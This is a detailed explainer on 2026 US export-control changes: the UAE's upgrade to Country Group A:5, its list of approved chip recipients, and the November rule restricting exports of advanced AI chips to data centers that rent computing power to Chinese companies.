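The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives military reasons for the move first, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States granted in September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies that operation as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The UAE fought in that war, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles, according to the Hindustan Times. The Federal Register notice also cites the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

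Like the UAE, India was a Major Defense Partner when BIS upgraded it in 2018, but India had also joined three of the four international export control arrangements. The UAE belongs to none of them, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out. BIS instead cites the UAE's system for controlling trade in sensitive goods and the export control officer BIS keeps there to help stop diversion. Outsiders will find these harder to check than membership, and the notice gives no figures on how well either has worked.

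Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration, and after the war began they went directly to the White House and pointed to India's upgrade, the Hindustan Times reports. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, led the effort. He also controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that the rule favors, and is an investor in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

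### The May 2025 AI agreement and the chips that followed

The chip part of the rule carries out an agreement the two governments signed during President Trump's May 2025 visit to the UAE. BIS calls it the US-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework, and Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* calls it the AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE gets access to American chips and promises in return to protect them from diversion and to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. The main project is a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi.

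Reuters reported in May 2025 that preliminary terms under discussion would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

The licenses BIS granted in 2025 covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 for chips equal in computing power to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a much newer chip. The two figures use different units, so they can't be added together. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that the November approval depended on security assurances and on a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards for the data centers that use the chips.

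On May 8, 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips had arrived. The batch was the first under the new partnership, but Microsoft says it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration.

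In May 2026, the first 200 megawatts of the campus were due to open "very soon". If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips. That is nearly three times the number BIS licensed for G42 in November 2025, so the campus needed many more approvals or a rule that made them unnecessary.

Public information about chip volumes will probably get worse. BIS no longer receives license applications for the companies on its list, so it will have no license totals to announce for them. Exporters still have to file electronic export records, but the government does not usually publish those by customer.

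The rule also changed how the United States can hold the UAE to its investment promise. Licenses for Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar those countries spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department considered extending a similar requirement to very large buyers worldwide, then withdrew the draft in March 2026. Supplement No. 8 contains no investment condition, and in its July announcement BIS merely reports that the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment. If the UAE fell behind on its investment, an exporter shipping to G42 would not be breaking the rules, and BIS would have to respond by changing the list.

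### The two limits BIS added

BIS could have changed only the country table. Instead it attached one condition to STA and another to chips.

An exporter can use STA for the UAE only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved entities that Supplement No. 8 lists for STA. No other A:5 country has a list like this. The condition is in a new paragraph of the EAR, section 740.2(a)(26), and in footnote 5 to the UAE's entry in the Group A table.

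Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that other parties to the sale, including purchasers and intermediaries, do not need to be on the list. An unlisted Dubai trading company could buy security cameras for a Microsoft data center, and an unlisted warehouse could hold them on the way, as long as Microsoft's subsidiary is the final recipient and user. For military items, STA separately requires every party to have appeared on an earlier US license or similar approval.

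The chip condition is necessary because the UAE's exit from D:4 would otherwise have ended the group-based license requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country, as an unconditional move would for Saudi Arabia. BIS therefore kept the requirement by naming the UAE, and exempted listed recipients. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* concludes that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

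Both conditions apply to transfers within the UAE as well as to imports. Microsoft's subsidiary can receive H100s as NLR (no license required), but it needs a license to sell them to an unlisted company in the UAE.

From July to November, only part of the chip condition was written into the regulations. For the less powerful ".b" chips, BIS rewrote section 742.6 to name the UAE and exempt approved entities. For the ".a" chips, which include the H100, the condition appeared only in the rule's preamble, as Baker McKenzie noted. The regulations still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so BIS only had to announce that it would enforce that requirement in the UAE, except against approved entities.

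This gave the restriction on unlisted companies a firmer legal basis than the exemption for listed ones. The license requirement was in the regulations, while whether G42 could receive an H100 without a license depended on BIS's explanation and a cross-reference in Supplement No. 8.

The November 2026 rule corrected this. Deleting the worldwide requirement would have left BIS with no license requirement to enforce in the UAE for the more powerful chips, so BIS wrote a UAE requirement and the exemption for approved entities into section 742.6. Holland & Knight lists this as a new license requirement, while Legal 500 describes it as preserving the UAE's treatment under the July rule. The text is new, but buyers in the UAE face the same requirement as before. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval.

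The November rule lets American companies in the UAE avoid the license requirement only if they are on BIS's list. In the five countries the rule added by name, they can avoid it if their suppliers file reports. An American cloud provider that is not listed can therefore receive H100s in Kuala Lumpur without a license but needs one in Abu Dhabi, even though the UAE is in A:5 and Malaysia is not.

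### Who is on the list

Supplement No. 8 has three categories of approved entity:

| Category | AI chips and servers: exempt from the chip license requirement | STA |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |

BIS calls both benefits "license-free". For chips, this means the regional stability control requires no license, while for everything else it means STA is available.

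#### Government agencies

The approval covers UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.

That exclusion matters a great deal in the UAE, where state-owned companies run much of the economy. BIS promoted the rule as a way to supply oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. But Abu Dhabi's national oil company and the company that owns the country's nuclear plant are both state-owned, and neither was on the original list, so an American supplier of controlled pumps or valves could not use STA to ship to either when the rule took effect.

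The rule doesn't define "government agencies of the UAE", so it's unclear whether the term includes agencies of the seven emirates, such as Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which each have their own government. An exporter selling to an emirate's agency should ask BIS first.

#### G42 and Core42

The two Emirati companies on the list are Group 42 Holding, known as G42, and its subsidiary Core42, which runs cloud and data center services. BIS approved them for advanced computing items only. Unlike the entries for American companies, G42's entry does not include subsidiaries in general. It names only G42 Cloud Technology, so an exporter can't assume that the approval covers other G42 companies.

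Under a note in Supplement No. 8, the approval also expires automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS publishes a notice to the contrary. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as April 10, but the published rule has April 6.

According to the preamble, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to BIS to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, which implies that they could keep it without applying if they did become US companies. The note has no such exception. An exporter following only the note would have to stop unlicensed shipments to G42 on April 6, even if G42 had become a US company, unless BIS had published a notice. The note is part of the regulations and the preamble is not, so G42 would be wise to get that notice whether or not it becomes a US company.

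BIS did not define "U.S. companies" either. The term could mean companies registered in the United States, headquartered there, or owned mostly by Americans. According to the Hindustan Times, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors. That would meet the strictest of these definitions if G42 also moved its headquarters. If it changed only its registration, it could remain under Emirati control and still claim to qualify.

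The expiry would apply to new shipments and transfers, and the rule doesn't require G42 to give up chips it has already received. The expiry could still disrupt shared projects, because every end user of a shipment must be approved. If G42 lost its approval, an American partner importing chips with G42 as an end user would need a license too.

#### The eight US companies

The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Each company and its subsidiaries have both permissions. BIS says STA will let them bring in security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras, and other controlled goods they need to build data centers.

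The approval covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parent or sister companies. The list names "Google LLC", a subsidiary of Alphabet, so by the list's wording Alphabet's other businesses are not covered. The rule also doesn't specify how much of a company Microsoft, for instance, must own for that company to count as a subsidiary. This leaves some doubt about whether the approval covers joint ventures with Emirati partners, which are common in the data center business.

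Other American companies that might want chips in the UAE, such as Anthropic and the cloud provider CoreWeave, were not among the eight.

#### MGX

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company specializing in AI, is not on the list. Instead, BIS wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX still needs a license for chips and cannot receive anything under STA.

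The promise may now give MGX little advantage, because since November BIS has presumed approval for chip applications from any unlisted company in the UAE. It may help most with servers, whose encryption and national security controls have their own review policies, or in joint ventures where MGX invests and another company is the buyer.

### How a company gets on the list

Companies in the UAE, including American companies operating there, can ask BIS to add them by requesting an advisory opinion under section 748.3(c) of the EAR. The request can be for chips, STA or both.

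The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the Secretary approves, to start the process of adding it. BIS assesses companies case by case, based on US security and foreign policy interests and the company's compliance capabilities and track record.

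The 30-day limit applies only to the decision. An approved company still has to wait for BIS to amend the list, and the rule sets no deadline for that. It also doesn't provide for automatic approval if the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline. The officials whom the Secretary must consult do not include the Defense Department, which normally takes part in reviewing license applications.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), which reproduces the regulations as of late August 2026, lists only the original entries. Companies had had only seven weeks to prepare requests by then, so the lack of new entries is weak evidence of how BIS will treat those requests.

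Listing in Supplement No. 8 suits a company that buys often, because the supplement sets no limit on the number of chips an approved company can receive, while a license covers specified quantities and parties. For a single order, a license application with a presumption of approval may be simpler.

BIS's estimate of about 50 fewer license applications a year is a poor measure of the rule's importance. BIS attributes the reduction to the additional license exceptions and doesn't mention chip applications that are unnecessary because the license requirement no longer applies. One application can also cover thousands of chips. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that greater access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

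### What the whole country gained

Some effects of the move apply to every buyer in the UAE, listed or not, because BIS attached no condition to them.

The most important changes concern missiles and drones. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the special limits on goods and American services for rocket and drone programs in D:4 countries no longer apply to the UAE. Before July 10, an American engineer needed a license to help an Emirati company develop a reconnaissance drone with a range of 400 kilometers. Now the engineer generally doesn't, unless the drone is for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or another restriction applies. BIS's announcement lists support for the UAE's drone programs as one purpose of the change.

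The license exceptions that the D:3 and D:4 listings had narrowed, such as TMP and GOV, also cover more goods than before.

A:5 membership also has effects that BIS did not limit to the list. The United States limits Americans' support for advanced chip factories in China, and the July rule did not change the exemption from those limits. As worded, the exemption now covers Americans working for Emirati companies, unless a D:5 or Macau entity owns a majority of the company. Emirati chip designers may also be able to qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, which Israeli designers cannot do.

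The treatment of Emiratis abroad is less clear. According to the preamble, the government and approved companies are now eligible for STA, "including deemed exports and deemed reexports to UAE nationals". An Emirati engineer who works for Microsoft in Texas seems to fit that description. If the engineer works for an unlisted Texas company, section 740.2(a)(26) may rule out STA, because the law treats releasing technology to the engineer as an export to the UAE and the recipient is not on the list.

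### Five buyers

Five Emirati buyers each want the same three products: a bare H100 classified under 3A090.a, an eight-H100 server with encryption classified under 5A002.z, and a thermal imaging camera that needs a license for the UAE but qualifies for STA. None of the buyers has a Chinese parent, and none of the sales involves a restricted use or user. The table shows how each product ships under the rules in effect since November 2026, with a German company for comparison.

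| Buyer | H100 chip | Eight-H100 server with encryption | Thermal imaging camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE ministry | NLR | ENC | STA |
| State oil company | License | License | License |
| G42, until April 6, 2027 | NLR | ENC | License |
| Microsoft subsidiary | NLR | ENC | STA |
| Unlisted startup | License | License | License |
| German company | NLR | ENC | STA |

**The ministry.** A federal ministry has the same three results as the German company. For the camera, the usual STA paperwork applies.

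For the server, the seller needs to know how the manufacturer classified the encryption. License Exception ENC has stricter terms for some encryption products going to governments outside its own list of favored countries, and the July rule did not add the UAE to that list.

The UAE's armed forces can also receive American military parts under STA. Sellers to the German military usually use License Exception GOV instead, which requires no consignee statement. That part of GOV depends mainly on membership in Country Group A:1, which does not include the UAE, so a direct sale to the UAE air force would probably have to use STA.

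The ministry can also receive cybersecurity tools under License Exception ACE more easily than before, now that the UAE has left Group D.

The state oil company needs a license for all three products, because government ownership does not make it a government agency. The ministry cannot order on its behalf, because every end user must be on the list. If the company hires a listed American firm to run its data center, whether a license is needed depends on who uses the chips. A data center that the American firm owns and operates for many customers has a stronger case for needing no license than one it installs for the oil company's exclusive use.

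The company's simplest option is to request an advisory opinion for STA. BIS named oil and gas equipment as one of the rule's purposes, so a company with a good compliance record has a reasonable case. Until BIS lists the company, its suppliers still have to apply for licenses to ship controlled equipment, unless another exception applies.

The bare H100 can be exported to G42 without a license (NLR), but the camera needs one because G42 cannot receive it under License Exception STA. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters that G42's approval differs in this way from that of the American companies.

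The server is the hardest case. G42's entry approves it to receive advanced computing items "consistent with" section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which contains the regional stability requirement. That section covers servers in 5A002.z and exempts approved entities from needing a license. Read in isolation, this looks like permission to ship the whole server without further authorization.

The section can remove only the license requirement that it creates. The server is also controlled for national security and encryption under other sections of the EAR, and the July rule does not lift those controls for G42. STA would not help even if it were available for G42, because it excludes encryption items.

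The exporter can use ENC instead. Before July, section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) blocked ENC for AI servers going to the UAE because the country was in D:4. BIS left that section unchanged in the July rule, but the UAE is now outside the groups it covers, so the block no longer applies. Legal 500 reports that the November rule preserved the UAE's favorable treatment under the July amendments. G42 can therefore receive the server without a license, but only if the manufacturer has met ENC's classification and reporting conditions. If the server does not qualify for ENC, the exporter needs a license despite G42's chip approval.

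A server in 4A090 or 5A992.z has neither of those two controls, so it can go to G42 as NLR.

If BIS does not renew the approval, G42 will be in the same position as the startup for all three products after April 6, 2027.

The chip ships to the Microsoft subsidiary as NLR and the server under ENC. For the camera, the subsidiary signs a consignee statement and the seller sends notices, as they would in Germany. The only extra step is to confirm that the buyer is a subsidiary of the listed company and that no unlisted company will use the goods.

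The data center control that BIS introduced in November also applies to approved entities such as Microsoft, so the company could still need a license if it supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies from Abu Dhabi.

A private Emirati AI startup that is not on the list needs a license for the H100 and the server. The presumption of approval makes refusal less likely, but the startup still has to wait, and the license covers only what the application describes.

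Joining A:5 gave the startup no access to STA. The exceptions it does have are these:

- **GBS, LVS and TSR**, which come from the UAE's place in Group B. Steptoe confirms that exceptions available before the rule remain available, if the item's ECCN allows them.
- **TMP, TSU, AVS, APR, ACE and BAG**, with fewer limits than before July.
- **ENC**, for ordinary encryption products.

None of the three Group B exceptions can replace a license for the H100, because none of them lifts the chip's regional stability control. ENC doesn't lift that control either, so it can't replace a license for the server.

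Two exceptions for advanced computing items could help in narrower cases. ACM may apply if the startup wants H100s to build into servers it makes. ACA, which covers products such as the RTX 4090 gaming card, is less certain. BIS has described it as an exception for D:1 and D:4 countries, and the UAE is no longer in either group. The July rule does not mention ACA. A seller who used ACA for customers in Dubai before July should check with BIS before using it again, because under a literal reading, gaming cards could need a license for the UAE with no exception available.

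The startup can also rent time on H100s that a listed company operates. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A cloud customer does not receive the chips, so an ordinary rental should not make the startup an end user that must be on the list.

The treatment of very large rentals is less certain. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained in November that, for Chinese-owned companies, its headquarters rule also covers chips exported on behalf of a customer that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It is unclear whether BIS would apply the same test in the UAE. If it did, and a startup rented most of a listed company's data center, that company's next shipment of chips could need a license.

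## License rules that apply whatever a country's group

Some license rules depend on companies and what they do with the chips, so a country's move to a better group doesn't lift them. Germany has been in A:5 since BIS created the group, but a data center there still needs a US license for an H100 if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. Since November 2026, it can also need one because of who rents its computing power. BIS can separately require licenses for a country by name, as it did for Singapore.

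### The headquarters rule

The headquarters rule applies to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau, so exporters should check D:5 membership in BIS's own table. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), for example, still lists Cambodia in D:5, though BIS removed it in February.

BIS introduced the rule in November 2023 in section 744.23, among the controls on restricted users and uses. The AI Diffusion Rule moved only the requirement for the more powerful ".a" chips into section 742.6, so BIS's later decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not put the requirement for ".b" chips in doubt.

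In its May 31, 2026 guidance confirming the rule for ".a" chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed genuine data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to keep using, storing and servicing the chips they have "until further notice." BIS offered no similar relief to suppliers who had shipped chips without a license, and it pointed readers to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

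The rule affects very large orders. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, citing a House disclosure of November 19, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without action, neither approving nor denying them. Malaysia and Indonesia were not in any Group D column, and an ordinary local company could have bought the same chips with no license required (NLR).

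### What "for an entity" means

Section 744.23 requires a license for chips that are "for an entity" with one of these headquarters links. In the preamble to the November rule, which Holland & Knight quote, BIS said this phrase covers not only the company that receives the chips but also a company that buys them, directly or indirectly, for someone else to hold, and one that remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. Many companies had taken the phrase to mean only the company that receives the chips.

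BIS added that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to recipients. On BIS's reading, a supplier would have broken the law if it shipped H100s to a Malaysian operator in 2024 knowing that a Chinese company would rent 60 percent of the data center. BIS advises companies in that position to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

Law firms have objected to this. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable." National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) argues that BIS has made the prohibition retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service.

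BIS's earlier advice strengthens the objection. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict cloud access to chips, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed the new law.

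The 2009 opinion does not settle the matter because it concerned whether a cloud provider exports anything when a customer logs in. The headquarters rule concerns the earlier shipment of chips to the data center, which is an export under any interpretation. BIS could be right on both points. But its claim about the past is harder to reconcile with its description of the new data center control as a "logical extension" of existing controls, which suggests that it saw a gap to fill. A supplier facing a penalty over a 2024 shipment could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

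It is also unclear how the 50 percent test applies to customers who rent whole machines. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) raises this question about "bare-metal" servers, each of which a provider rents to a single customer. If BIS applied the test to each server, a Chinese customer renting one machine would exceed 50 percent. The wording that Holland & Knight quote refers to the data center's total computing power, so such a rental would not trigger the rule unless it took up more than half of that total.

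### The five named countries

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries.

Naming a country in the rule overrides its group. Singapore is in none of the D columns that trigger the chip requirement, and its A:6 listing would exempt it even if it were in one. Chip exports to Singapore now require a license anyway, because BIS added the five countries to section 742.6 as a separate ground for requiring one. If BIS also named Israel, Israel would lose its A:6 exemption in the same way.

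Singapore also has a less favorable review policy than some countries of concern. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. BIS presumes approval for D:1 and D:4 countries. Under these policies, a bank in Riyadh should have a better chance of getting H100s than a bank in Singapore, though BIS has published no approval rates under the new rule.

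BIS named the five because of diversion risk. National Law Review notes that four of them (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand) regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above the rank of their economies. Some of those chips served Chinese customers without leaving the importing country. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

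BIS exempted from the license requirement recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, but not those from A:5 countries. A German company's Singapore office therefore needs a license for H100s, while Microsoft's subsidiary there does not.

Suppliers have to report shipments to the excluded companies every month under a new section, 743.10. Each report must include:

- every party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of each parent company
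- the final destination, and any end user other than the consignee
- each product's ECCN, name, TPP and quantity
- the date of each shipment or transfer

BIS can use these reports to add up the computing power each American company has installed in the five countries. License applications would have given BIS similar information before shipment, when it could still refuse a license.

### The data center control in section 744.24

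BIS also added a control on supplying chips that will be rented out. Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies in every foreign country, including those in A:5. It covers the chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, 4A090 computers, the ".z" products, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

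The table shows how many units it takes to exceed the threshold, by National Law Review's calculation:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

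Four racks is a tiny amount by current standards. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Even if all the chips had been H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the threshold.

The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use, not to the size of the data center. BIS's 50 percent test under the headquarters rule works the other way, so the two catch different arrangements:

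- A data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. That is about 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold, but it is 60 percent of the site. On BIS's reading, the headquarters rule applies.
- A data center with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to the same company. That is only 1 percent of the site but about 15.8 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies.

BIS reviews license applications under section 744.24 case by case, but A&O Shearman reports a presumption of denial for nearly all other transactions involving D:5 countries and Macau.

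WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no exception for data centers that American companies operate. An American cloud provider in Singapore can receive its chips without a country-based license but still need a license because of its customers. License exceptions don't remove this requirement. The control doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent H100s in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

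#### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between "linked data centers", because BIS counts their computing power together. Data centers are linked if their network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Paris from an operator whose two sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million TPP.

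Ordinary cloud companies connect their sites, so the rule's effect on them depends largely on how closely sites must work together before BIS treats them as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to covered companies from the rest, and calls the counting method a key issue for public comments.

The control also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, it applies if the supplier has reason to know that a customer from outside the D:5 countries is training AI models for a D:5 company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company. A Japanese software company that rents H100s in Osaka to train a model for a Chinese client could therefore count toward the data center's total.

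#### Changes of use after delivery

A data center can come under the control years after it receives its chips. Suppose a German operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and they ship as NLR. A year later, it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it starts the service. The same applies to an operator that bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

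Suppliers who ship without a license must now warn the recipient that they are doing so, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies also can't rely on the de minimis rule, which normally exempts foreign products with little US content, if they know someone will use the product in a restricted data center.

This part of the control is the most open to legal challenge. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service, the provision of computing power, and doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it do so. BIS can answer that it is regulating the chip and its use. The EAR already treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS has long restricted the use of ordinary goods in missile work. But a cloud customer never holds the chips, unlike the restricted user in those cases, who usually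 holds the goods.

#### Customer checks

Suppliers can't avoid a license requirement that depends on their knowledge by asking no questions. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. Under a note to section 744.24, BIS also expects the supplier to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

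The checks cover control as well as ownership because BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. For example, a Chinese company could move a subsidiary's headquarters to Singapore and sell most of the subsidiary's shares while still directing its work.

In practice, a data center in an A:5 country now has to show its chip supplier who its customers are, even if none of them is Chinese. The supplier then has to judge the answers of customers it has never dealt with. Intermediaries will make this difficult. ChinaTalk reports that the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

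BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular shipment needs a license. After such a notice, the company can't argue that it lacked knowledge.

#### The exclusion for recommender systems

No license is needed if the data center provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, for example for online stores and social media companies. BIS excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

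The exclusion for chips used only for recommendations could be large, because a video app can use many thousands of chips to choose what each user sees next. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance also develops large AI models, and the same H100 can switch between ranking videos and training a model within a day. The supplier's report alone can't prove that a chip is used only for recommendations, so the strength of the control will depend heavily on how BIS checks.

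#### Services that already existed

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before November 19 must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS did not define "significant" here, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift for operators that already have their chips and have not changed how they use them. Even if the legal duty is unclear, an operator that ignores the deadline may be unable to get more chips, and few data centers can accept that for long.

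#### How much the control could affect

ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about who the tenants are, but even a quarter of those 1.2 million H100s would be hundreds of times the threshold.

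BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, so the rule's effect will depend on a few decisions about large operators and on enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is odd for a regulation that BIS has to enforce. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

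### Which chip designers count as "authorized"

Chinese companies can also design their own processors and order them from a foreign factory. To limit this, the November rule requires factories and chip packagers to get a license before shipping certain advanced chips to any destination, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS approves companies individually. An authorized designer must, among other conditions, have its headquarters in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country.

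Membership in A:6 alone does not qualify a country's chip designers. Mexico is in A:6 but qualifies because it is also in A:1. Israel is in no qualifying group, so TSMC needs a license to ship an unapproved Israeli startup's advanced chips, even to Israel. Holland & Knight expects such designers to face immediate disruption.

It is less clear whether an Israeli designer can still avoid the requirement by showing that its chip falls below the 3A090.a limits. Greenberg Traurig writes that designers in D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and the five named countries can no longer do this, and Israel is in D:4. BIS's summary says the affected places are those that face a license requirement for AI chips, but Israel does not face one. An Israeli company that makes less powerful chips for cars or phones would need to settle this with BIS.

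ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the rule has led TSMC and Samsung to begin pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi. It expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but warns that BIS licensing has become very slow.

### The warning to governments and the Entity List

BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a downgrade of the country's export control status. BIS could also add the people and companies involved to the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. It gives no test for what counts as tolerating evasion.

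Downgrading some of the countries BIS is most worried about would mainly hurt American companies. Malaysia, for example, has no A:5 or A:6 status to lose, and Malaysian buyers already need licenses. If BIS moved Malaysia to D:4, American cloud companies there would lose the benefit of their exclusion, because it does not cover the D:4 requirement.

The Entity List contains companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (BIS, 2024). A listing adds license requirements and limits most license exceptions for any transaction in which the listed company or person is a party. Each entry has its own license review policy.

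### What could still change

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (December 3, 2026) describes the rule BIS issued in November and mentions no amendments. Public comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027. Some law firms give January 18, the sixtieth day after the rule's publication, but that is a federal holiday.

BIS can change the rule after reading the comments, which will likely address the threshold, the definition of linked data centers and the treatment of US data centers. The deadline for existing services is 29 days after comments close, so operators with Chinese customers will probably have to apply for licenses before they know whether BIS will revise the rule.

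## The arguments over giving a country favored status

When BIS puts a country in A:5, it stops reviewing many ordinary sales there before the goods ship. BIS and the UAE government say the UAE belongs in A:5 because it is a partner that controls sensitive goods and invests in the United States. American chip companies add that individual licenses take too long. Critics in Congress and at policy institutes answer that a country's group gives BIS little information about a particular buyer, and that BIS loses the chance to attach conditions to sales when it stops reviewing them.

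### Whether the status matches a country's own controls

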